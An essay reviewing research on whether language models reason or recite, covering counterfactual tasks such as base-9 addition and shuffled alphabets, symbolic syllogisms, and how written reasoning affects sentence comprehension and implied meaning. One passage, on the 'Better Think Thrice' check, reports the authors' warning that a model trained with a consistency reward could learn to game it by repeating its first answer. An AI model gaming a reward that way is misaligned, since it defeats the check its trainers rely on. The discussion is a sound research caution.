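When a model translates the word for "programmer" as "apple", it may have understood the prompt's definition, followed an instruction without much understanding, or just copied an English word from the prompt.

Copying alone doesn't explain the translation results well. The models could copy the word "apple" just as easily after "may mean" as after "means", yet they used it much less after "may mean". Repeating the definition five times in a row also didn't encourage copying, though it should have if the models were only copying.

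In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models only recombine surface patterns in text. They described invented languages in words and gave no examples of correct output. One prompt listed rare pairs of letters but asked for a story in ordinary English. Another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The rare pairs typically made up 0.2% of GPT-4o's ordinary story and 57% of its story in the new language, so listing the pairs in the prompt was not enough to make the model use them. Two other models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, showed a similar contrast, but a Llama base model showed no reliable difference.

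Zimmerman and colleagues' hardest task was a translation in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, so copying didn't help. For instance, "two" had to become "2". Qwen with reasoning switched on typically scored 0.65 on a measure of similarity to the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match, and was occasionally exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, Qwen without reasoning also did far worse, and the other two models typically scored zero. The researchers claim only that some models can sometimes work from the meaning of a description, not that the models understand language as people do. These results support that limited claim.

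Obeying a definition is harder to separate from understanding it, because obeying it requires applying it. GPT-5.5 with reasoning used or ignored the new meanings as instructed, so it must have recognized what the instructions required. But it could have applied the new meanings by replacing one word with another, such as "plum" with "bridge". An inferentialist might accept this as understanding, because the model could then draw from "plum" all the inferences it already draws from "bridge". Nearly everything the model understands about bridges would then come from pre-training, with the prompt supplying the link between the two words.

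A more demanding test would use a meaning that English has no single word for. Eisenschlos and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, with 20 definitions inspired by foreign words such as the Spanish "estrenar", which means to wear something for the first time. PaLM scored 76%, about the same as on their other invented words, so its accuracy didn't seem to depend on having an English equivalent.

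One could combine this with a limit on where the definition applies. Suppose a council report defines a "plum" as a bridge that closes at high tide. The prompt also contains a letter from a baker who has never seen the report, saying he has left a plum on the table. The model has to determine whether a cyclist can cross the plum at high tide, and whether the baker's friend can eat the one on the table. The right answers are no and yes. Changing "high tide" to "low tide" in the definition should then change only the answer about the cyclist.

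A model that replaces "plum" with "bridge" everywhere would miss the effect of the tide and call the baker's plum inedible. A model that follows the definition but ignores its limits would get the cyclist right and the baker wrong. Repeating the test with an invented word in place of "plum" in the report would show whether any remaining errors come from the old meaning of "plum" or from trouble with the definition.

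Researchers could also change a passing model's internal record of the report's definition. If the model has one connected meaning for the word, its answers about the tide, the cyclist's route and the delivery delay should change together, and it should still treat the baker's plum as edible. If only one of the first three answers changed, the model would more likely be relying on separate responses that happened to agree.

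## Do failures on altered tasks show recall instead of reasoning?

An experimenter can also keep the usual meaning of every word and change a rule of the task instead. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary base 10 but 100 in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. The method of adding column by column is the same in both bases.

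A model might answer a new question by blending stored answers to similar ones. Millière and Buckner call this interpolation and contrast it with extrapolation, which means handling cases unlike those in training. Ordinary text contains far more sums in base 10 than in base 9, so a model that interpolates between familiar sums should do much worse in base 9. A model that has learned to add in general should manage both bases.

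### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and PaLM-2 on altered versions of 11 tasks. For example, the models had to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, run programs in a variant of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places. They did substantially worse than on the original versions, and in arithmetic some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most of the altered tasks, they still did better than chance.

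A model might fail such a test because it didn't understand the new rule. To check this, the researchers asked easier questions that also depended on the rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but the other models sometimes failed them, which makes some of their low scores harder to interpret.

Those models are long out of date, but the details of their results still help in interpreting tests of this kind. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. As the numbers grew longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the others. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap with base 10 but left it large in three of the four unusual bases. These results suggest that the models relied heavily on familiarity. But models that were better at the ordinary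 tasks were mostly better at the altered ones too, which suggests that the two versions draw on some of the same abilities. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

A model without a fully general method may also be doing more than reciting. A child who has learned to carry whenever a column reaches ten isn't reciting when she adds 4,817 and 2,966, but the same habit gives her wrong answers in base 9. Wu and colleagues allow for this by attributing part of their models' success to "narrow, non-transferable procedures". The child's procedure works for any digits, so it would count as reasoning by some of the standards discussed earlier, even though it works only in base 10.

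### How much can a drop in accuracy prove?

Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share m of the ordinary problems, and works out the rest with a success rate of r. On the altered problems it has nothing to recall and must work out every answer. If these problems are harder in themselves, its success rate there is only h × r, where h is at most 1. Then

ordinary accuracy = m + (1 − m) × r

altered accuracy = h × r

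Suppose the model scores 95% on the ordinary problems and 60% on the altered ones. If both are equally hard, h is 1, r is 60% and m is 87.5%, so the model recalls most of its ordinary answers. But if h is about 0.63, the same scores fit a model that recalls nothing and works out 95% of the ordinary answers. We can't tell from the drop alone which case is true. Even in the first case, the model can reason its way to 60% of the answers when it can't recall them.

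So the answer depends on h, which usually can't be measured directly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be harder than base 10 because its sums have more digits on average, and that base 11 may be harder because it needs an extra digit symbol. In another of their tasks, a model had to name a given note of a famous tune in an unusual key. Musicians often do this by recalling the tune in its usual key and then transposing it, which adds a step that the ordinary version lacks.

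Their arithmetic results do partly control for difficulty. Sums in base 8 are on average longer than in base 9, and base 16 needs more symbols beyond 0–9 than base 11, yet the models did better in bases 8 and 16. These difficulties can't explain the better results, so familiarity with bases 8 and 16 is the more likely cause.

A cleaner control would train two small models from scratch on text that is identical except that one sees mostly base 10 and the other mostly base 9. If each did well in its own base and equally badly in the other, the whole drop would come from familiarity, because base 9 would be no harder than base 10. If the base-9 model did worse in base 9 than the base-10 model did in base 10, part of the drop would come from difficulty.

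### The rearranged alphabet

One dispute about difficulty began in 2023, when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as people, or better, on several kinds of analogy. Some problems used strings of letters, such as asking what "i j k l" should change to if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e". Most people answer "i j k m".

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) set the same kinds of problem but printed a new alphabet in the prompt, with 2 to 20 letters moved or with symbols in place of letters. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people solved 75.4% of the simplest problems and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did clearly worse with the unfamiliar ones. On the most complex problems, both people and models did badly. GPT-4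 evidently understood the new alphabets in one sense, since even for letters that had moved, it named the next letter every time and the previous one 97% of the time.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that GPT-4 was bad at counting, not at analogies. They argued that a solver has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, which language models of the time did poorly. With a fully shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 solved only 21.7% of the problems. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people. Told not to run code, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code.

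In a 2024 version of the reply, Webb and colleagues give an example in which "q a h v" changes to "q a h m" and the model has to change "k w b f" in the same way. The model wrote a program to look up the letters' positions, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17, and moved "f" two places to get the correct answer, "k w b t". Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered. It did equally well with a new alphabet, so it wasn't remembering published problems. But on one type of problem it usually didn't look up the gap between the letters, and it got nine out of ten of those problems wrong.

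Lewis and Mitchell argue that a solver only needs to know which letter comes before or after another, which GPT-4 could identify, and doesn't need the letters' positions. They add that code helped less on problems about sorting or repairing a sequence, and that Webb and colleagues hadn't tried it with alphabets of symbols.

Both sides may be right about GPT-4, because their checks measured different things. To name the letter after "f", a model only has to find "f" in the printed alphabet and copy what follows. To solve the analogy, it must also work out the distance between the old and new letters in the example. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters that were at most two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time, worse than guessing within that range. So GPT-4 could pass every comprehension check and still lack an ability the task requires.

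Lewis and Mitchell's results show that GPT-4's skill with the ordinary alphabet didn't carry over to unfamiliar ones when it had to answer unaided, whereas people's did. The reply shows that GPT-4 could find a rule and apply it to new letters once it had the letters' positions, which is hard to explain as retrieval of similar problems. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether noticing that two letters are neighbours is part of seeing an analogy or only a preliminary to it. Lewis and Mitchell seem to have the stronger case for adjacent letters, since you don't need to count to see that one follows the other.

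An answer marked wrong may still follow a valid rule. If "x k l y w" changes to "x y l k w", the rule could be to sort the letters into the new alphabet's order or to swap the second and fourth letters. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of the code-running model's errors fitted a valid alternative rule, and they cite almost the same figure for people.

Counting doesn't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results as well. When GPT-4 had to fill in the missing entry in a grid of numbers, it was right 81.0% of the time if the gap was at the end, but only 47.7% if the gap could be anywhere. People did slightly better when the gap could be anywhere, rising from 71.5% to 77.1%. A gap at the end is easier for GPT-4 because the answer is the next thing in the text, as in pre-training. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its scores, so it seems to have depended more on a familiar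 layout than on familiar numbers.

Newer models have changed the picture for letters. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them the shuffled-alphabet problems from Webb and colleagues' study. These are the percentages they solved when the letters involved were one or two places apart:

| Model | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
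| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models now beat the 51.5% that people scored on the two-place problems in the earlier study. The failure was therefore a limitation of particular models, not of language models in general. GLM-5.3's score halved when the distance grew from one place to two, which suggests that some models still have trouble with positions. The results don't settle the argument about counting, because Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code. They also used a single alphabet, and the problems had been online for over two years, so some models may have seen them in training.

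### Reasoning with symbols instead of words

A more drastic alteration replaces meaningful words with symbols. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 facts and rules to reason from. For example, if Lisa is Alice's sister, Alice is Bob's mother, and a mother's sister is an aunt, then Lisa is Bob's aunt. The models did well when the relations had their ordinary names, but struggled when those names were replaced with symbols such as "r1" and "r2" or when the rules contradicted common sense. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mostly on associations between words to produce what only looks like a chain of logic.

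They also replaced the people's names, which made little difference. This means that the models were relying on words such as "sister" and "aunt", and that unfamiliar symbols were not a problem in themselves. But a model that has already learned the meaning of "aunt" can answer without using the rules in the prompt. With symbols, it has to pick out the right rules from a set covering 28 family relations, which is a longer task for anyone. Giving the models only the rules they needed would show how much of the difficulty came from finding them.

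Symbols can even make reasoning easier. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave small models syllogisms to complete, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Llama 3.2 1B preferred the correct letter every time. With real words it was right 81% of the time when the premises were true and 70% when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." On a simple problem, the associations of familiar words can interfere with reasoning.

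The study also looked for the mechanism inside GPT-2 Medium, a model with only pre-training. At first the model tends to repeat the first premise and answer "B". Some of its attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) detect that B has occurred twice, another suppresses B, and others carry C forward to the answer. Performance fell when the researchers disabled these heads, but the model did as well as before when they kept these heads and replaced the output of all the others with averages. The same mechanism worked when they changed the letters to numbers or "all" to "each".

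With real words and true premises, these heads were still enough to restore the model's performance. With false premises they were still necessary but no longer enough, and there were signs that other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, interfered. So this model had a procedure that applied to any content, but its knowledge of the world could disrupt that procedure, which means a wrong answer about blond pilots doesn't show that the procedure is missing.

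It is less clear how general the procedure is. It met all of Kim and colleagues' criteria for only 4 of the 15 valid forms of syllogism they tested, and the model did very badly on several of the others. They counted an answer as correct if the model preferred C to B, which it could often do just by avoiding the repeated word. Invalid arguments would be a useful control. For example, a model that avoids the repeated word would complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which doesn't follow.

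### People reason better about what they believe

Being swayed by content doesn't show that a system doesn't reason, because people reason and are swayed by content too. For example, people often accept this argument: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. It is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not be students. People are much less likely to accept the same argument when "are professors" replaces "write essays".

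Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* that people and models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of PaLM 2, share this bias. The researchers also tested both on a well-known puzzle about cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on the back, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. Both people and models did better when the rule was realistic, such as an age limit for drinking alcohol. In an earlier study that the paper cites, even academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time.

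The bias almost disappeared on easy inferences. When told to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models usually concluded that seas are smaller than puddles. Content seems to matter most when the logic is hard, as we would expect if people and models use it to supplement reasoning rather than replace it.

The comparison undermines the argument that a drop in accuracy shows an absence of reasoning. It doesn't show that people and models reason in the same way, since different processes can produce similar errors. The similarity also has limits, since rearranging the alphabet in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment greatly affected GPT-4 but hardly affected people. Wu and colleagues suggest that people can adapt to unfamiliar conditions given enough time, although they didn't test this.

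### Training models to answer "what if" questions

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make models better at reasoning from unfamiliar assumptions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the accuracy of two small models trained this way fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when questions included rules that contradict fact. The paper goes too far in describing the models as consistently reciting what they had memorised, because a model that always recited would get almost nothing right on questions where the new rule changes the answer.

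Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, trained models on counterfactual questions. They argue that tasks like base-9 addition aren't strictly counterfactual, because the prompt states everything the model needs. A strict counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case when some of its details are hidden. For example, one of their programs takes a number x and picks a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If the program returned −4 for 10, what would it have returned for 20? Answering requires working out that r was 6, then keeping r fixed and changing x to 20, which gives 6 × 20 = 120.

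Strong models of the time, including o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, did far better when the question included r than when they had to infer it. The program is the same in both versions, so the gap shows that inferring r is difficult for the models but provides little evidence about recall.

The researchers then trained small Qwen models on short programs without loops. One group learned to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, and the other used reinforcement learning. These are the percentages of questions that the model with 7 billion weights answered completely correctly:

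| Test programs | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden values | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| With "while" loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Imitation helped mainly with programs like those in training. Reinforcement learning also helped with unfamiliar kinds of programs and with word problems about everyday purchases, where imitation did not help. So what the models learned through reinforcement learning was not tied to one kind of program, though their 8.1% on loops is still very low. Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate the models' written reasoning, and it found that the models trained with reinforcement learning usually planned the right steps and then miscalculated. If those ratings are accurate, the low score on loops resembles GPT-4's trouble with shuffled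 alphabets, where difficulty with a routine step hid the model's ability.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a check that works without knowing the right answer. A model answers a question, changes one of its assumptions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. Suppose six apples cost £2 each, for a total of £12. If the price rises to £3, the total becomes £18, and when the price goes back to £2, the total should be £12 again. If the first and last answers differ, the model tries again. The method took about four attempts on average and improved accuracy on altered mathematics and programming problems.

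The check can also serve as a reward in training, but Lin and colleagues warn that a model may then learn only to make its first and last answers match. A model that ignored the change and answered "£12" all three times would pass. Checking the middle answer would catch this, but someone would have to know that it should be £18.

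## Does reasoning before answering improve a model's grasp of meaning?

A model that writes out its steps can solve problems that it can't solve in a single forward pass. Suppose the first plum on a road has a limit of ten tonnes. Each later plum has half the limit of the one before if that number is even, and three tonnes more if it is odd. The limits run 10, 5, 8, 4, 2, 1, and the obvious way to find the sixth is to work out each one in order. A network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have worked out, so a long enough chain needs more layers than the network has. But if the model writes down "5", that number becomes part of its input, and the next forward pass can start from it.

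Written reasoning should therefore help with a sentence if understanding it takes a long chain of steps, each depending on the last. Many sentences don't seem to need such a chain. To decide who has the knife in "The burglar threatened the student with a knife", a reader needs several clues, but can work out each one without the others, and attention can combine them in a few layers.

### Sentences inside sentences

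Some sentences do have to be worked out in steps. In "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", a reader has to match the last noun with the first verb, then work outwards. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested models on 360 such sentences, with one to six nested clauses. Half described plausible events. The other half had the same grammar but odd content, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", so knowing what waiters usually do didn't help.

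Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions about these sentences with its reasoning mode off and on. These are the percentages it got right on the easiest questions, such as what the waiter did:

| Nested clauses | Plausible, off | Plausible, on | Odd, off | Odd, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 97.9 | 66.9 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 94.6 | 43.0 | 91.9 |

Reasoning added almost nothing when sentences had one nested clause, but with six, it more than doubled the score on implausible sentences. Without reasoning, the model apparently relied on what usually happens as the grammar got harder, and reasoning let it follow the grammar instead. This wasn't true of every model, since DeepSeek's and Google's models gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences.

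Reasoning also lowered Claude's score from 95.0% to 82.5% on slightly harder questions about odd sentences with one nested clause. Some of these questions only required counting the people or things in a sentence. In one case, both Claude and DeepSeek-R1 reached the right number, four, and then expressed doubt about it.

People find these sentences hard too. In a small pilot with 24 volunteers, accuracy on plausible sentences was 83% with one nested clause and 39% with three. The largest gains from reasoning were on sentences nested this deeply, which people rarely write.

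### What speakers imply

Implied meaning is a better test of everyday understanding. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model's weights the same and changed only how much it reasoned. One of their test sentences was "Some boys play". It is logically true even if all the boys play, but listeners usually conclude that not all of them do, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". The researchers asked whether the model would conclude that the speaker believes not all the boys play.

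Reasoning made Qwen3-8B 28 percentage points less likely to say yes, and Qwen3-32B 51 points less likely. With "or", which usually suggests "not both", the drops were 36 and 47 points. GPT-5 and 30 of 40 open models moved towards the literal reading of at least one of these words, while four moved the other way.

Yet reasoning helped Qwen3-8B when the implied meaning depended on the situation. Its accuracy rose by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers, such as "I'd rather just go to bed". It also became 22.2 points more accurate at recognising the assumptions behind a sentence.

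The researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at various points and made it answer, to see where its reading of "some" changed. It chose "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% once it had finished reasoning. So the model became more likely to choose this everyday reading early in its reasoning, but had almost entirely abandoned it by the end.

This isn't necessarily a loss of understanding. Strictly speaking, "Some of the tests failed" is consistent with all of them failing. The question's wording may also matter, since a model that reasons for longer may take "conclude" to mean "prove". In that case, reasoning would have changed how the model interpreted the question rather than the sentence. Kou and colleagues found the same shift in most models with a format that avoided yes-or-no answers. But in that format, the question was whether the conclusion follows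 from the sentence, which encourages a strict reading even more.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, included remarks from real conversations. For example, "We're close to the golf course" implies that the speaker's family plays golf near home. These are the percentages of implied meanings that GPT-5.4 and a group of people recognised:

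| Where the implied meaning came from | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 89 | 83 | 100 |
| Causal links in news reports | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| Short made-up exchanges | 76 | 81 | 91 |
| Real conversations | 44 | 44 | 78 |

Reasoning made no difference where the model was furthest behind people. The samples were small (50 real conversations and 31 news items), so a gap of a few points may come from one or two items. The scores for "some" are also doubtful evidence of understanding, because GPT-5.4 with reasoning still accepted 96% of the "not all" interpretations when the researchers left out the speaker's words.

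The benefit of reasoning was clearer when a later remark withdrew what an earlier one had implied. On the news items, GPT-5.4 detected 65% of these withdrawals without reasoning and 87% with it. On real conversations, it detected fewer than 40% either way, while people detected 92%.

Other results are similarly mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that longer reasoning helped models recognize a speaker's social intent when their first reading was too literal, but sometimes led them away from a correct first answer on trick questions about which part of a sentence a word applies to. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning made no significant difference on two tests about other people's minds. More reasoning did harm elsewhere, which the paper links to very complex questions.

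Gains on metaphor tests are especially hard to interpret because a model could improve without understanding metaphors any better. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' scores depended more on sentence length and shared words than on whether a sentence contained a metaphor.

Evidence on ambiguous words is more limited. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) describes training small models on written explanations of why a word has a particular sense. However, the prompt used to generate these explanations already contained the correct sense, so they were written to justify a known answer, not to find one. A direct test would compare how well the same model chooses senses with reasoning on and off.

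### The contrast with mathematics

Reasoning has a much more consistent effect on mathematics. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared direct answers with written reasoning in 14 models on 20 sets of questions, and found that written reasoning produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

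Those models are now old, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar contrast in some current ones. Their questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. A model passes a group only if it answers all four correctly in four attempts each, so occasional slips cost a lot. These are the percentages of groups that some of the models passed at high and low reasoning effort:

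| Model | Mathematics and symbols, high | Mathematics and symbols, low | Reasoning and language, high | Reasoning and language, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 57.2 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.0 | 57.2 | 83.7 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.0 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5 | 95.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |

GPT-6.2 Astra fits the expected pattern almost exactly, but the next two models, Sol and Argon, lost a lot in both columns. Neon hardly changed, probably because it still wrote an average of 787 tokens of reasoning at low effort, compared with 14 for Astra and none for Argon. The language category also includes logical deduction and everyday physics, and only three of its 18 groups test implied meaning, so the drops for Sol and Argon may have little to do with language.

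The benefit of reasoning therefore differs between mathematics and language, but not sharply. It seems to depend on whether a task needs many dependent steps. Working out a long sum does, and so does understanding a sentence with six nested clauses, but understanding a simple remark usually doesn't.

### Real facts and invented ones

If reasoning let a model work entirely from the text it is given, the model should do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar topics. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with their MemoReason benchmark. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with invented names, numbers and dates. An AI system drafted the questions and the rules for replacing these details, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the questions and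 answers needed correction.

Some questions only required finding a statement in the text. Others required arithmetic, working with dates, or another kind of inference. The answers to some questions changed with the invented details, while others stayed the same in every version. Other questions had no answer in the text, so the model should have declined to answer.

All nine models did worse on the invented versions when the answer also changed. The drops on reasoning questions ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and all were statistically significant. For nearly every model, the drop was largest on inference questions. When the answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse.

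Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the real-world answer, so recalling that answer instead of reading the text cannot be the main cause of the errors. This is weaker evidence about how models answer questions on the real articles, because a text in which every name is new contains little to prompt recall of the Apollo programme. A sharper test would count real-world answers when only some of the names have changed. In the models whose results the researchers plotted, accuracy was lowest when about half of the details were replaced and partly recovered when everything was invented. Mixing real and invented facts seems to cause a conflict that a wholly invented text avoids.

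When the answer changed, all nine models also did worse on questions that only required finding a statement. Six of the drops were significant, and the largest was 9.3 points. So the effect isn't confined to reasoning. Invented names may be harder to keep track of, and a model that mixes up who is who will make mistakes in reasoning too.

Training a model to reason didn't remove the accuracy gap between real and invented articles. The researchers compared two versions of OLMo-3, only one of which was trained to reason before answering. On reasoning questions, that version was 15.0 points more accurate with real articles and 12.6 points more accurate with invented ones, so its gap was 2.4 points wider.

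The difference between the two versions' gaps came mainly from questions that the text didn't answer, which suggests a narrower effect than a general dependence on familiar facts. On questions whose answers changed, the gaps were almost the same, at 8.1 and 7.8 points. On questions that the text didn't answer, the reasoning version did 5.5 points worse with invented articles, while the other version did 4.2 points better. The reasoning version had apparently become more willing to answer when it should have declined. The two versions also had different training, so this isn't a comparison of one model with its reasoning on and off.

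GPT-OSS-20B does allow such a comparison. Medium effort raised its accuracy from 90.8% to 94.3% on real articles and from 87.7% to 89.9% on invented ones, and high effort lowered both slightly. The gap between real and invented articles stayed between 3 and 4.5 points, and the changes in it were not statistically significant. Reasoning improved the model's overall accuracy but did not stop its prior knowledge from affecting its answers.

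### Can reasoning reach what training stored?

A model may be unable to use a fact that appeared in its training data. The best-known example is the reversal curse, described in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023). When asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time. When given the parent's name and asked for the celebrity, it was right only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented facts stated in only one direction, such as that a particular person composed a particular piece. When asked who composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

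Models can easily reverse a fact that the prompt states, so they can make the inference that "mother" or "composed" supports. Their failure here seems to come from how the weights store facts, rather than from a poor understanding of those words. Written reasoning can get around the problem, because a model can list possible celebrities, recall each one's mother and compare the names. This works only if the list includes the right celebrity.

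Reasoning helps more directly when a model has to combine two facts. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts in separate documents, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when they had to give the spouse's birthplace immediately, but usually succeeded when they wrote out the steps. The first step puts the spouse's name into the text, and the model can then recall the second fact as it would for a direct question. However, Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly half of the two-step questions described earlier without writing out any steps first.

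Models can also combine information across documents during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, with each distance in a separate document. The models could then say that the city was Paris, without written reasoning and without seeing the distances again. The difference is probably that all the documents were about one city, so training could combine the evidence in what the model stored about that city. The two-step questions instead require the model to use one recalled fact to recall another.

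The results on MMLU suggest that reasoning helps less when a question asks for a single fact, but there are exceptions. Kelly and colleagues ranked 20 kinds of task by how much extra reasoning helped. Recognising that something never happened or doesn't exist came seventh, just after simple arithmetic, although only three groups of questions tested it. On these questions, a model has to avoid an answer that sounds right but is wrong, and reasoning gives it a chance to check.

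### Where does the ability come from?

The experiment that made a base model begin its response with "Okay" suggested that much of the ability to reason is present before reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) seems to support this. It reports that reasoning models told to skip their long reasoning did at least as well as before when they were given enough attempts and only one had to be right.

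Part of this is arithmetic. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and a model that succeeds 60% of the time has a chance of almost 100%. The result therefore shows that the models have the ability without long reasoning, but not that they are equally reliable without it. It also can't show that pre-training supplied the ability, because these models had already been trained to reason.

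*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary assistants. The reasoning models recovered from mistakes two to three times as often on two sets of questions, one of them mathematical, but the ordinary assistants recovered better on a set of logic questions. The gap between the two kinds of model was large for some reasoning behaviours and small or reversed for others. This fits the view that later training strengthens some habits the model already had. However, ordinary assistants have also had post-training, so they are only a rough guide to what pre-training supplies.

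The results on "some" are more informative, because Kou and colleagues followed models through their training. They measured how often each version chose "not all" when it answered without reasoning. The OLMo-3 base model did so 76% of the time. The figure fell to 40% after the model learned to imitate written reasoning, and to 32% by the end of reinforcement learning. But when the developers applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the base model, the figure was 78%. In Tülu-3, another model family, most of the change came when developers trained the model on people's preferences.

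Even if pre-training supplies most of the ability to reason, post-training can change how a model interprets ordinary words, including when it isn't reasoning. The direction of the change depends on the post-training method. A Qwen model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 chose "not all" 86% of the time, up from 41%. These comparisons are between released versions, which can differ in several ways, but they count against the idea that post-training only teaches a model to use what it already has.

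### When the steps are wrong

Written steps can be wrong even when the answer is right. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) cites a study in which chains of thought that made no sense still improved performance on certain tasks. This may be because any extra text gives the network more forward passes, which would also explain why a meaningless count from 1 to 300 helped Gemini 3 Pro. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, most of them from the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step but then gave a different answer.

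A lot of written reasoning also seems unnecessary. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often kept writing long after they could first have given the right answer.

The content of the written reasoning can still affect the answer. When Kou and colleagues cut off the reasoning at different points, the answer changed depending on where they cut it. *Understand the Implication* (2025) found that models trained to write out their thoughts became worse at working out implied meanings when the researchers disrupted those thoughts. Even so, a reader can't assume that each written step is the reason for the next.

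Højer draws a stronger conclusion, that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what models do. He describes a model as a function κ that gives a probability for each continuation of a text x, and proposes two measures of how logical it is. The first is how far the probabilities move when someone changes the text in a way that leaves its logic the same. If t(x) is the changed text, a logical model should satisfy

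distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

for some small ε. The second is how probable the model considers a conclusion y that follows from x by a valid rule:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

A perfect reasoner would have ε and δ of zero. Højer argues that models only approximate this because they are trained to match text and nothing in their design enforces logic.

The measures are useful, and MemoReason comes close to testing the first one, since swapping the names in an article shouldn't affect the logic of a question about it. Accuracy drops after the swap, so ε isn't zero. But the experiments on beliefs and syllogisms showed that people don't reach zero either, so a nonzero ε doesn't mean that a model isn't reasoning.

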